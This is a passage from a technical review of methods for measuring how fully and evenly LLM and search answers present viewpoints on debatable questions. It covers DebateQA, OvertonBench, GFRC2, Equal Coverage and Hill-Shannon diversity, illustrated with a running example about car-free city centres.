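PPL(*Y* | *X*) = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *X*, *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁))

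Perspective Diversity = Σⱼ PPL(partial answer *j* | answer + "Please restate.")

*X* is the text given to the small model, and *Y* is a partial answer of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words). If the small model gives each token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Despite the measure's name, a lower score is better, because it means the answer contained more of the partial answers' content.

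The formula adds up the perplexities, but the published scores look like averages. The number of rejected partial answers implies nearly four perplexities per question. Each is at least 1, so the sums would average nearly 4 or more, and GPT-4o's score is only 3.07.

The second measure, Dispute Awareness, is the share of answers that an LLM judge classifies as indicating that the question is debatable. The table shows results for 1,000 test questions. Perspective Diversity comes from Qwen2 0.5B and Dispute Awareness from Phi-3 medium. The prompt did not tell the models that the questions were debatable.

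| Model | Average length (tokens) | Perspective Diversity (lower is better) | Dispute Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 434 | 3.07 | 0.952 |
| Llama 3 70B | 432 | 3.09 | 0.945 |
| Phi-3 small | 412 | 3.50 | 0.899 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 395 | 3.12 | 0.947 |
| Llama 3 8B | 381 | 3.51 | 0.928 |
| Qwen2 7B | 255 | 4.18 | 0.895 |
| GPT-4o mini | 252 | 4.09 | 0.937 |
| Phi-3 mini | 218 | 4.82 | 0.716 |
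| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 199 | 4.63 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 169 | 5.60 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 141 | 5.28 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 72 | 6.56 | 0.792 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models recognise debates well but vary widely in how fully they present them, and that larger models generally do better. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

Length is a simpler explanation for much of the variation. Ranking the models by answer length gives almost the same order as ranking them by Perspective Diversity, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97 (1 means identical orders). Longer answers surely do contain more viewpoints, so this isn't purely an artefact. But the measure has no validity score to offset the advantage of writing more, and any extra detail that resembles a partial answer makes that answer easier to predict. Comparing two models whose answers differ greatly in length therefore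 shows little about which one uses its space better.

The score also depends heavily on the prompt. On a sample of 200 questions, asking for comprehensive answers improved GPT-4o mini's score from 3.91 to 2.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 4.63 to 3.14. The table therefore reflects the models' default answers, not how many viewpoints they can present.

Giving the models retrieved documents had mixed effects in a test on 100 questions. Ordinary RAG improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 4.63 to 4.12 and GPT-4o mini's from 4.02 to 3.94 (lower is better). The three open models got worse, with Qwen2 7B going from 3.79 to 5.96. An agent that alternated between reasoning and searching did better than ordinary RAG with all five models, though the open ones still did worse than with no retrieval. Limiting retrieval to trusted domains also helped all five. The sources might have been better, but the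 partial answers also came from those domains, which made the retrieved pages more likely to contain wording that improves the score.

The first version of *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) compares Perspective Diversity with human judgement. Three annotators compared 500 answers, written by five models to 100 questions, and largely agreed with one another (correlations of 0.84 to 0.91). With GPT-2 as the small model, Perspective Diversity had a Spearman correlation of 0.825 with the human rankings, compared with 0.706 for G-Eval, a method in which GPT-4o grades the answers. This is good evidence that the measure tracks what people think of as a comprehensive answer. It doesn't settle the question of length, because the annotators may have preferred longer answers too.

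The judge agreed with human labels for Dispute Awareness about 80% of the time. Dispute Awareness is a much weaker requirement than coverage, because an answer could say that people disagree about car-free centres and then give only the supporting side. Xu and colleagues also warn that optimising for this measure might produce models that present settled facts as open debates.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people who hold each view whether an answer represents it, whereas all the methods above compare one text with another. They recruited 1,208 US participants who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity and were representative by political party. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political questions from Model Slant, a study of perceived bias in language models. The other 45,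 such as "Is piracy theft?", come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world asked chatbots.

Each participant answered three of the questions, so about 60 people answered each question. Participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then rated answers from eight models by how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted to agree, disagree or stay neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

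An algorithm adapted from Polis, a tool for online public consultation, uses these votes to group people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint in the reference set. Participants approved of 85% of the statements they saw from their own group and 49% of those from other groups, so the groups reflect real differences but overlap a lot. People can agree for different reasons, so the members of a group don't necessarily share a single position with a single reason.

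A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. For a model *M* and a question *x* with a set of viewpoints *W*(*x*):

coverage(*M*, *x*) = (number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*) that the answer covers) / |*W*(*x*)|

The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the size of its group. In the car example, an answer that covered everything except V4 would have an unweighted coverage of 0.80. If 5% of people held V4, the answer's weighted coverage would be 0.95, so weighting could make the omission easy to miss.

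In a poster on the benchmark, Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the two versions with a question about carbon emissions. Forty-nine participants wanted strict rules, three wanted rules that also protect the economy, and eight opposed regulation. The o4-mini model represented only the first group and Llama 4 Maverick only the second. Both have an unweighted score of 1/3, but when groups are weighted by size, o4-mini scores 0.82 and Llama 4 Maverick scores 0.05.

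The table shows the scores for all eight models, adjusted for differences in the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | Political | Values (PRISM) | All, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.398 | 0.289 | 0.433 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.398 | 0.268 | 0.442 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 | 0.485 |
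| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.387 | 0.261 | 0.427 | 0.490 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 | 0.442 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 | 0.428 |

On average, an answer covered 39% of the viewpoints. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would give 16.9%, so the models represented more than one on average. If a viewpoint counted as covered when any of the eight models represented it, coverage would be only 68.7%.

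The differences between the models were small, and only Gemma's overall score differed significantly from the average. The choice of questions mattered more. o4-mini was best on the political questions and second worst on the others, while DeepSeek V3 was worst on the political questions and best on the others. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings that people would give newer models on the political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.348, GPT-5.1 scored 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.188, the lowest of the eleven models.

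The low scores don't necessarily mean that the answers left viewpoints out. On a question about gun control, seven of the eight models were scored as covering none of the six viewpoints, but their answers probably mentioned gun violence or the right to own guns. People may give a 3 to an answer that mentions their view in one sentence and then moves on. OvertonBench therefore sets a higher standard than a text-matching method, which counts any mention, so scores from the two aren't comparable.

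On the weighted scores, a model that represented only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and every model except DeepSeek V3 fell below that. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this may be because ratings vary more within large groups, so that even people who share a view don't all feel that an answer represents it.

Small groups also make the score for any single question unreliable. The political questions had 9.6 viewpoints on average, which leaves about six people per group, and many groups were smaller. The paper's full results list four viewpoints for the carbon question, not the three on the poster, and judging by the weighted scores, only one person held the fourth. Including it lowers o4-mini's coverage from 0.33 to 0.25. On the question about gay conversion therapy, three models scored only 0.15 although 82% of participants held the two viewpoints those models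 covered. Small groups probably don't distort the overall averages much, since coverage fell only slightly as the number of viewpoints rose (a correlation of −0.17).

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tried thresholds from 3.6 to 4.0 and describe the rankings as highly robust. The top three models stayed the same, but the median Kendall's tau with the original ranking was 0.64 for the unweighted scores, so about 5 of the 28 pairs of models changed order. This is unsurprising because the scores are so close.

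### Coverage and political neutrality

Model Slant measures neutrality by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is more politically slanted. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared its results with their own for the seven models and 15 questions in both studies. Models that seemed more neutral tended to have lower OvertonScores, with a correlation of −0.41. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage but ranked second most slanted in Model Slant.

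Such a trade-off is plausible. An answer can seem neutral by making a few bland centrist points that represent hardly anyone, while an answer that states several positions forcefully may strike some readers as biased. But the evidence is weak, because with only seven models, a correlation of this size would arise by chance about a third of the time even if neutrality and coverage were unrelated. The result is enough to show that an evaluator shouldn't use one as a substitute for the other, but not that making a model more neutral reduces its coverage.

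### Naming the missing viewpoints

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that studies of Overton pluralism measure how much a model covers without discussing which topics it leaves out. An answer that omitted V2 (more public space) instead of V4 would also have a coverage of 4/5, but it would affect readers quite differently. Similarly, a model that misses a different viewpoint on every question could have the same average score as one that consistently misses the concerns of disabled people. Text-matching methods already produce a list of unmatched viewpoints, so publishing it takes almost no extra work. Perspective Diversity has no such list because it doesn't check whether a particular viewpoint is present.

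## Measuring how much room each viewpoint gets inside an answer

The example answer has a coverage of 4/5, but coverage doesn't measure how evenly an answer treats the viewpoints it includes. To measure that, an evaluator needs a substitute for rank, because the viewpoints in an answer have no rank.

### What can replace rank

The best-known substitutes come from generative engine optimisation, the practice of rewriting web pages so that AI-written answers feature them more prominently. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, point out that average rank no longer describes a website's visibility, because answers cite sources at different positions and give them different amounts of text. Their simplest measure is a share of words:

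word share of a source = (words in the sentences that cite it) / (words in the answer)

If a sentence cites several sources, each source gets an equal share of its words. A second measure also multiplies each sentence's words by *e*^(−position / number of sentences), so earlier sentences count for more and the last one has a weight of about 0.37. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) still uses close variants of both measures.

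To measure viewpoints instead of sources, an evaluator can count the words that express each viewpoint. When a sentence contains more than one viewpoint, counting words by clause is better than dividing them equally. For example, "Streets would be cleaner and safer, although shopkeepers on the ring road say that they would lose trade and get their deliveries late" has 23 words. Equal division gives 11.5 words each to V1 and V3, but only six words express V1.

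A viewpoint's prominence depends on more than its word count. Position matters if readers stop early, order matters if the first argument frames the rest, and wording matters because an answer can endorse one viewpoint and distance itself from another. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against combining different kinds of visibility into one number unless the weights reflect an explicit objective. The same advice makes sense for measuring the prominence of viewpoints.

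### Share of words

In the example answer, 180 of the 200 words match viewpoints in the reference set. V1 (cleaner, safer streets) gets 60 of those 180 words, or 33.3%. V2 (public space) gets 16.7%, V3 (shops and deliveries) 27.8%, V4 (access) 0% and V5 (after transport improves) 22.2%.

With equal targets of 20%, the total variation distance is 0.23. Most of this comes from V4, which is 20 percentage points short, while V2 is three points short. If we count only the four viewpoints that appear and set each target at 25%, the distance falls to 0.11. The answer therefore divides its space fairly evenly among the viewpoints it includes, and its main fault is omitting V4. Replacing the 20 words about charging drivers with 20 words on V4 would lower the original distance from 0.23 to 0.15.

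The calculation leaves out the 20 words that express no listed viewpoint. Counting them as a sixth category with a target of zero would raise the distance slightly, to 0.25. Leaving such words out matters more for padded answers, since an answer with the same 180 words of argument and 800 words on the history of traffic planning would have the same shares as this one. An evaluator should therefore also report how much of the answer expresses any listed viewpoint, which is 90% here.

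Word share is easy to calculate and explain, but it is an imperfect measure of how much attention readers give each viewpoint. Readers may remember one blunt sentence longer than a vague paragraph, and they may notice a heading more than its length suggests.

### Position and order

Suppose the example answer presents the viewpoints in the order V1, V2, V3, V5 and ends with the driving fee. The table shows how two position discounts change the shares. The linear discount falls from 1 at the first word to 0 after 1,000 words. The exponential discount applies the formula from *GEO* to words instead of sentences.

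| Viewpoint | No discount | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 33.3% | 35.5% | 43.7% |
| V2 | 16.7% | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| V3 | 27.8% | 27.0% | 23.8% |
| V4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| V5 | 22.2% | 20.5% | 15.2% |
| Total variation distance | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The linear discount hardly changes anything, because 200 words is only a fifth of the assumed limit. The exponential discount has a large effect because it depends on position relative to the length of the answer. The last sentence always gets 37% of its full weight, whether it comes after 50 words or 2,000. Real readers presumably finish short answers more often than long ones, so a fixed weight is hard to believe. Aggarwal and colleagues justify their discount with studies of clicks on ranked results, which are weak evidence of how people read paragraphs.

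With the exponential discount, order alone can change which viewpoint has the largest share. If the same answer opened with its 50 words on shops, V3's share would rise from 23.8% to 37.3%, and V1's would fall to 34.0%.

Order may also influence readers who finish the whole text. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people judge political answers, put the "for" side first in exactly half of its balanced answers on each issue so that order could not distort the comparison. An evaluator of a deployed system cannot control the order, but can run each question many times and report how often each viewpoint comes first. A model that always opens with the supporting side has a consistent tilt even if it gives both sides the same number of words.

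### Wording that endorses or distances

Like a simple count of viewpoints, word share ignores whether an answer states a reason as fact or attributes it to someone. It can even point the wrong way, as with these two sentences:

- Closing the centre would make the air cleaner.
- Some shopkeepers claim that closing the centre would cost them trade.

The second sentence has eleven words and the first has eight, partly because attributing a claim takes extra words. A system that attributed every opposing argument and asserted every supporting one could therefore appear to give the opposing side more room than it really does.

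A simple remedy is to label each passage as asserted, attributed or rejected, and to report a separate word count for each label. In the example, all 60 words on V1 might be assertions and all 50 on V3 attributions. That difference in wording is accurate if measurements clearly show that car-free streets have cleaner air and the effect on trade is uncertain. It is harder to defend when the viewpoints differ over values, for example if the answer asserts that public space matters more than convenience.

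### GFRC and readers who stop partway

Measuring each viewpoint's share of all the words in an answer assumes that people read to the end. *Fairness-based Evaluation of Conversational Search* (Sakai, 2023) introduces GFRC, a score designed to also reflect what people have seen if they stop earlier. It extends the group fairness and relevance (GFR) framework from ranked lists to conversations with a chatbot.

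In GFRC, word position replaces rank. Sakai assumed that people read 250 words a minute and spend at most five minutes, which gives a limit, *L*, of 1,250 words. The weight of nugget *n* falls in a straight line until that limit:

weight(*n*) = max(0, 1 − (*wc*(*n*) − 1)/*L*)

Here *wc*(*n*) is the position of the nugget's last word. The relevance score adds up the weights, each multiplied by the nugget's gain, a number from 0 to 1 for how relevant it is:

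*R* = (2/(*L* + 1)) · Σ weight(*n*) · gain(*n*)

The factor in front caps the score at 1, which a conversation would reach only if every word completed a perfectly relevant nugget. The fairness score, GF, compares the distribution of groups named in each of the system's replies with a target distribution, and averages the similarity (1 minus the divergence) over the replies. GFRC is an average of the relevance and fairness scores.

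The main test of the measure was FairWeb-2, a task in the Japanese search evaluation series NTCIR. *Overview of the NTCIR-18 FairWeb-2 Task* (Tao, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) describes 54 topics that asked for researchers, films or YouTube content. A fair conversation about researchers would name people with different pronouns and at different career stages, which the task estimated from citation counts. The task grouped films by region of origin and popularity, and YouTube content by number of subscribers. The conversational part of the task set *L* at 1,000 words and attracted only four entries, one of them from the organisers.

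*Evaluating Group Fairness and Relevance in Conversational Search* (Sakai, Tao and Song, 2025) identifies several weaknesses in GFRC, which averages relevance and fairness scores. On one topic, the winning system scored 0.009 for relevance, 0.73 for fairness by pronoun and 0.40 for fairness by career stage. The relevance score was so small that it barely affected the average. Position also affects only the relevance score, so a reply that named five men and then one woman would get the same fairness score as one that named the woman first.

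### GFRC2

Their replacement, GFRC2, averages over readers who stop at different points, as GFR does, except that they stop at the ends of relevant nuggets:

GFRC2 = Σ (share of readers who stop at a nugget) · (their experience)

Experience is the average of a usefulness score and one or more fairness scores, all based on the text up to that point. Usefulness is nugget precision, the share of the words so far that belong to relevant nuggets. Words in a highly relevant nugget count double:

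nugget precision = (weighted relevant words) / (weighted relevant words + other words)

The worked example is a request for researchers who have published at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The first relevant nugget, Yoshua Bengio's name and web address, ends at word 33. The software split it into two words, and each gets a weight of 2 because the nugget is highly relevant, so the weighted count is 2 × 2 = 4. Another 31 words come before it, so nugget precision is 4 / (4 + 31) = 0.114.

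The target for fairness by pronoun is a third each for "he", "she" and other. Readers who stop here have seen only a "he", so the distribution is (1, 0, 0). Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target is 0.459, so its similarity is 1 − 0.459 = 0.541. Fairness by career stage is 0.405 because Bengio is in the most-cited group. The experience score for these readers is (0.114 + 0.541 + 0.405)/3 = 0.353.

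Fairness by pronoun stays at 0.541 for the next two names, both men, rises to 0.770 when the fourth is a woman, and falls to 0.733 after two more men. Fairness by career stage never changes, because all six researchers are in the same group. Sakai, Tao and Song recommend plotting these values along the conversation, which is more informative than the total.

The GFRC2 total allows for up to 1,000 relevant nuggets and is calculated as if a thousandth of readers stopped at each one. The winning system named six relevant researchers, so 99.4% of the imagined readers stop at nuggets that don't exist and add nothing to the score. The winner scored 0.0027, compared with 0.0020 for the organisers' system, which named five. Most of that lead comes from the extra name, since the average experience per name was 0.45 for the winner and 0.41 for the organisers' system.

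The system also contributes little to the low precision in the first step. GFRC2 counts the whole conversation, so 30 of the 31 other words come from the user's request. Counting the request makes sense when measuring the user's effort, but it would lower the score of an answer about car-free centres when the question is long.

### Adapting GFRC2 to viewpoints

FairWeb-2 scored groups of people and things named in a reply, such as women researchers or little-known films. To score viewpoints, an evaluator would define a nugget as a passage that expresses a viewpoint in the reference set, treat each viewpoint as a group, and choose a target distribution. Counting should start at the first word of the answer.

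The nuggets should also be weighted in proportion to their length, because a viewpoint can take up ten words or 100. Counting every nugget equally does little harm when each is a researcher's name and web address, which take up only two or three words. The shares of readers who stop at each point should add up to 1, because otherwise splitting an answer into more nuggets could raise its score.

With these changes, the fairness part of the score for the example answer looks like this:

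| Readers stop after | Word | Similarity to equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (cleaner, safer streets) | 60 | 0.39 |
| V2 (public space) | 90 | 0.59 |
| V3 (shops and deliveries) | 140 | 0.75 |
| V5 (after transport improves) | 180 | 0.88 |

If a quarter of readers stop at each point, the average is 0.65. Readers who stop after 90 words have seen two arguments for closing the centre and none against. Moving V3 into second place would help them, and an opening sentence that named all five viewpoints would help even more. The final value is high (0.88) even though the answer omits V4, which is another reason to report coverage separately.

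Nobody seems likely to test such a version at NTCIR soon, because the organisers discontinued the task. *Evaluating the Modesty of RAG Systems at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that scores whether systems are correct and suitably confident, not whether they are fair to different groups.

### How evenly an answer draws on its sources

The measures so far compare an answer with a reference set or a target. An evaluator can also compare it with its source pages to find out whether an imbalance came from the writing or the search.

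*Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces two measures of how much room each viewpoint gets. Earlier work mostly used proportional representation, which requires the mix of groups in a summary to match the mix in the documents. This works badly when documents repeat one another. Suppose six pages argue that closing the centre would clean the air, and three pages each make a different argument against it. A proportional summary would be two-thirds supportive, so it would have to repeat the point about air or leave out some of the opposing arguments.

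Equal Coverage avoids this because one statement can cover many pages at once. The steps are:

1. A language model splits the summary into simple statements, and near-duplicates are removed.
2. Each document is divided into chunks of about 100 words.
3. An entailment model estimates the probability that each chunk entails each statement. The highest value for any chunk becomes the document's score for that statement.
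4. The average over all the statements is the document's coverage.

If *p* is the average coverage of all the documents and *p*ₖ is the average for group *k*, then with *K* groups:

EC = (1/*K*) Σₖ |*p* − *p*ₖ|

A score of 0 means every group has the same average coverage. In a made-up example, two pages in favour of closing the centre have coverage of 0.6 and 0.4, and two pages against have 0.3 and 0.1. The group averages are 0.5 and 0.2, the overall average is 0.35, and EC is (0.15 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15.

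Coverage Parity (CP) shows whether a system leans the same way every time, which EC does not. It averages each group's signed differences over many summaries before removing the sign. If a second answer favoured the opposing pages by the same amount, the mean EC would still be 0.15, but CP would be 0. If both answers favoured the supporting pages, CP would be 0.15. A high EC with a low CP therefore indicates uneven answers with no consistent lean. The same approach would work for word shares, where averaging total variation distances also hides the direction.

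Li and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, on reviews, tweets and news articles. Every model gave more coverage to tweets that supported their target than to tweets that opposed it, and every model did the reverse with news articles. The leans were small, with a CP of at most 0.037. Their direction depended on the kind of text, so one data set is not enough to conclude that a model favours supporters or opponents in general. It is also unclear which model was best. Li and colleagues name Claude 3 Sonnet in their abstract, but in their tables Gemma 2 27B ranks first on EC and Llama 2 70B ranks first on CP.

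Human annotators sided with EC on 17 of 25 sets of short product reviews and with proportional representation on the other eight. The sets were chosen because the two disagreed about the summary. The result is reasonable support for EC on positive and negative reviews, but people may find it harder to judge fairness between political arguments.

EC can also give a good score to a text that uses very little of its sources. If no page supports any statement in an answer, every group has a coverage of 0 and EC is 0, the best possible score. This may be why, on news articles labelled by stance, summaries made of randomly chosen sentences had an EC of 0.018, while the models' summaries had 0.112 to 0.142. A random sentence usually matches only the article it came from, so coverage is low for every group. Evaluations that report EC should always report average coverage too.

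Neither measure can detect a viewpoint that is missing from the sources, so an answer without V4 could still have an EC of 0. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses both measures to train fairer summarisers, so the same limit applies there.

### Answer Bubbles

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to generative search. They took 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, and collected responses from GPT-4o mini without web search, GPT-4o mini with web search, Google's AI Overviews, and Google's ordinary results. As a check, they repeated the study on Perplexity's search with a Grok model. They use "answer bubble" to mean that people who ask different systems the same question get different sources and a different account, usually without knowing it.

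The systems used different sources. Huang and colleagues listed the 100 websites that each system cited most, then, for each pair of systems, divided the number of websites on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results was 68%, or 81 shared websites. GPT-4o mini with search had an overlap of 24% with AI Overviews and 25% with the ordinary results, or about 40 shared websites in each case.

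Much of the difference came from social media and forums, where people argue. These sites made up 13.4% of the websites in Google's ordinary results, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 0.1% of those GPT-4o mini cited. Encyclopedias made up 27.3% of the websites GPT-4o mini cited, compared with about 10% for both Google systems.

#### Fewer hedges

Huang and colleagues also counted tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", and words of certainty, such as "always". Tentative words made up 2.5% of GPT-4o mini's answers without search, 1.5% of its answers with search, and 1.0% of AI Overviews. Words of certainty fell less steeply, so the ratio of certain to tentative words was 0.49 in both systems that searched, compared with 0.39 in GPT-4o mini without search.

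In their abstract, Huang and colleagues describe this as "preserving confidence language", which is too strong, because words of certainty fell from 1.0% to 0.7% with search and to 0.5% in AI Overviews. The 60% figure also compares two companies' models, so search may not explain all of it. The 40% figure is better evidence because the model was the same. It still may not apply to every system, since tentative words made up 2.2% of Perplexity's answers, nearly the same share as in GPT-4o mini's answers without search.

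Fewer hedges might also be appropriate because most of the queries had factual answers, and a model that has just looked up who wrote a song has less reason to say "perhaps". On a debatable question, it matters more which viewpoints are hedged. An evaluator could measure this by counting hedges separately in the passages on each viewpoint, since a count over the whole answer doesn't show where they fall.

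#### Cited but little used

For 1,100 queries per system, Huang and colleagues split each answer into about 16 statements and compared these with the cited pages. They treated every page as its own group in the EC formula. AI Overviews scored 0.177 and GPT-4o mini with search scored 0.164, so AI Overviews seemed to draw on their sources less evenly.

However, Google doesn't show an AI Overview for every query, so the two averages came from different sets of queries. On the 338 queries for which both systems had a score, the values were 0.159 and 0.166, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Average coverage still differed, at 0.500 for GPT-4o mini and 0.440 for AI Overviews.

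Huang and colleagues interpret this gap as AI Overviews using less of what their sources contain. But the entailment test checks whether the page supports the answer, so coverage measures how much of the answer a page supports, not how much of the page the answer uses. In this sample, AI Overviews cited 5.0 pages on average and GPT-4o mini cited 2.7. When more pages contribute to an answer, each tends to support less of it.

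In AI Overviews, coverage of social media and forum pages was 22.1 percentage points below the average for pages cited in the same answer. Average coverage was about 45%, so forum pages had roughly half as much as a typical source. Coverage was 5.4 points above average for Wikipedia pages and 13.8 points below average for pages with a negative tone. Huang and colleagues conclude that a list of citations can make an answer look more varied than its text is.

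That conclusion is plausible, but the measure gives low scores to pages that make a single point. Suppose an answer about car-free centres has five statements, and only one, V4, comes from a Reddit thread by wheelchair users. The thread's coverage is then 20%. An encyclopedia article that summarises the whole debate might support four statements and get 80%. The thread would seem neglected even though the answer used its only argument.

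The results also depend on how the chunk scores are pooled. Taking the highest score for any chunk favours long pages, because they have more chances to match. When Huang and colleagues averaged over the chunks instead, pages under 200 words went from 21.7 points below average to 1.1 below in AI Overviews, and from 14.8 below to 1.8 above for GPT-4o mini. Most of the apparent bias against short pages therefore came from the pooling method. But averaging puts long pages at a disadvantage, because most of a long page is irrelevant to any one statement, so the true bias could lie somewhere in between. Taking the highest score may also have put forum pages at a disadvantage if the text collected from them was short.

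Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not measure ideology or test whether readers notice any of these differences. They collected the responses from one location at one time and did not have people check the entailment scores. Their study therefore does not show that generative search favours one side of any debate.

They suggest repeating the audit on political questions, with cited pages labelled by stance. Labelling the pages by viewpoint would be better still, because CP could then show whether a system regularly cites pages that express a viewpoint like V4 but omits it from its answers.

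## Comparing answers with search results on a common scale

In the car example, the ten search results cover all five viewpoints and the answer covers only four. But if each result has a 40-word snippet, the ten snippets total 400 words, twice the length of the answer. A comparison therefore has to state how much the reader reads. A few other choices can also change which format appears more diverse.

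### The reading budget

A reading budget is the number of words the evaluator assumes someone will read before stopping. The table shows coverage at four budgets. A viewpoint counts as covered when the reader has finished the snippet or passage that expresses it. The answer presents V1, V2, V3 and V5 in that order.

| Words read | Snippets finished | Coverage of the snippets | Coverage of the answer |
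|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

At 200 words, the answer covers more viewpoints than the list because three of the top five snippets express V1. The two formats cover the same number from 280 words until 400, when the list adds V4 at rank 10, which many people never reach.

The example also assumes that every snippet gives a reason as well as a stance, which a real snippet may not. If the snippets for V2 and V3 gave only the stance, the list's coverage at 200 words would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. An evaluator could favour either format through the choice of budget alone, so it is better to report coverage at several budgets.

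### Other choices that change the result

Full pages contain more viewpoints than snippets but take much longer to read. Suppose each page in the example has 800 words. After 200 words, a reader is a quarter of the way through the first page and has probably met only V1. The rest of the page might answer objections about shops and disabled access, so its full text could cover three viewpoints. But all ten pages total 8,000 words, 40 times the length of the answer.

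An evaluator could also match the number of items instead of the number of words. The answer makes six statements and covers 0.8 of the viewpoints, while the top six results cover 0.6. Comparing the answer with only the top result gives 0.8 against 0.2.

The number of answers matters because the text varies between runs. Suppose the system writes its answer ten times and includes V4 in three of them. The average coverage is 0.86, but the ten answers pooled together cover 1.0. The pooled figure describes what the system can produce, but seven in ten readers would not see V4.

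The score also depends on how broad the units are. V4 and V5 both concern transport, so a scheme of broad topics might merge them. The answer would then cover four topics out of four, and the score would not show that it omitted V4. Very fine units instead favour long texts. If the ten full pages made 200 different claims, the answer's six statements could cover at most 3% of them.

Snippets, single answers and equal word counts are probably the best choices for estimating what one person learns from one search. Full pages and many answers make more sense for estimating the range of information available to a whole population. Two recent studies made nearly opposite choices and got different results.

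### Counting claims in full pages and many answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues compared 27 language models with Google search on 155 topics. Most topics concerned a public figure or historical event from one of 12 countries, and others were general, such as free speech and nuclear weapons. Each model answered 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay, first without search results and then with text from the top 20. For the search baseline, the researchers typed each topic into Google and took the full text of up to 40 pages.

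This gave them 1.7 million responses and 70 million claims, which they grouped by meaning:

1. A language model splits each text into claims about the topic, three sentences at a time.
2. For each claim, an embedding model finds the six most similar claims among those already processed.
3. An entailment model tests each pair in both directions. A claim joins a cluster if it and a member of the cluster entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one.
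4. A second algorithm breaks up any cluster with more than 100 claims.

Testing entailment in both directions separates specific claims from general ones. "Closing the centre would cost shops a fifth of their trade" entails that shops would lose trade, but the general claim doesn't entail the specific one, so they count as two claims. The test also separates opposite claims, which can have very similar embeddings.

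The clusters are still imperfect. An LLM judge scored them 4.17 out of 5 for how well their members belonged together, but judged that about 14% of the leftover claims it checked should have been in a cluster. Each of those leftovers counts as a new claim and raises the diversity score. Forty web pages by different authors probably vary more in wording than one model's answers do, so these errors could raise the score for search more.

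### Hill-Shannon diversity and rarefaction

Wright and colleagues scored each set of claims with Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for species:

*D* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of claims that belong to cluster *i*. *D* is an effective number of different claims. It equals the number of clusters if they are all equally common, and is lower if a few dominate. A source with a score of 2,000 is twice as diverse as one with 1,000.

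In the car example, each search result counts as one claim and each viewpoint as a cluster. The shares are 0.4 for V1, 0.2 each for V2 and V3, and 0.1 each for V4 and V5. The sum −Σ *p* ln *p* is 1.47, and exp(1.47) is 4.35. The list contains five viewpoints but is only as diverse as 4.35 equally common ones, because V1 takes up so many results.

The score also depends on how much text the evaluator collects. The top five results from the same list have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which give a *D* of only 2.59.

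Taking the same number of claims from every source doesn't solve this. A repetitive model soon shows everything it has, while a varied source still has many claims that the sample missed, so equal samples would understate the difference between them. Wright and colleagues instead estimate how complete each sample is:

completeness = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) · [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ / ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)]

In this formula, *n* is the number of claims, *f*₁ is the number of clusters with exactly one claim, and *f*₂ is the number with exactly two. Many one-claim clusters suggest that further sampling would keep finding new ones. In the ten search results, two viewpoints appear once and two appear twice, so completeness is 1 − 0.2 × (18/22) = 0.84. This means that about 84% of further results from the same source should express a viewpoint already in the sample. For the top five results, completeness is only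 0.60. (Ecologists call this quantity "coverage", but it involves no reference set.)

The last step is rarefaction, which randomly discards claims from the more complete samples until all are about as complete as the least complete one. The search samples were much less complete than the model samples, and reducing the model samples to match would have discarded a lot of data. The researchers therefore used the least complete model sample as the standard and left any search sample below it unchanged. As a result, the scores probably understate how diverse search is compared with the models.

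### Search was more diverse than every model

Search had an average score of 3,110 and the best model, GPT-5, had 2,621, so search was at least 18.7% more diverse than any of the models. The gap was much wider for a typical model, which averaged about 940 when answering from memory and 1,600 when it had retrieved text, according to the researchers' regression.

Retrieval tended to help more for countries with more diverse search results, with a correlation of 0.73 between the gain and that diversity. Topics from the United States gained more than most, perhaps because the researchers ran their searches there.

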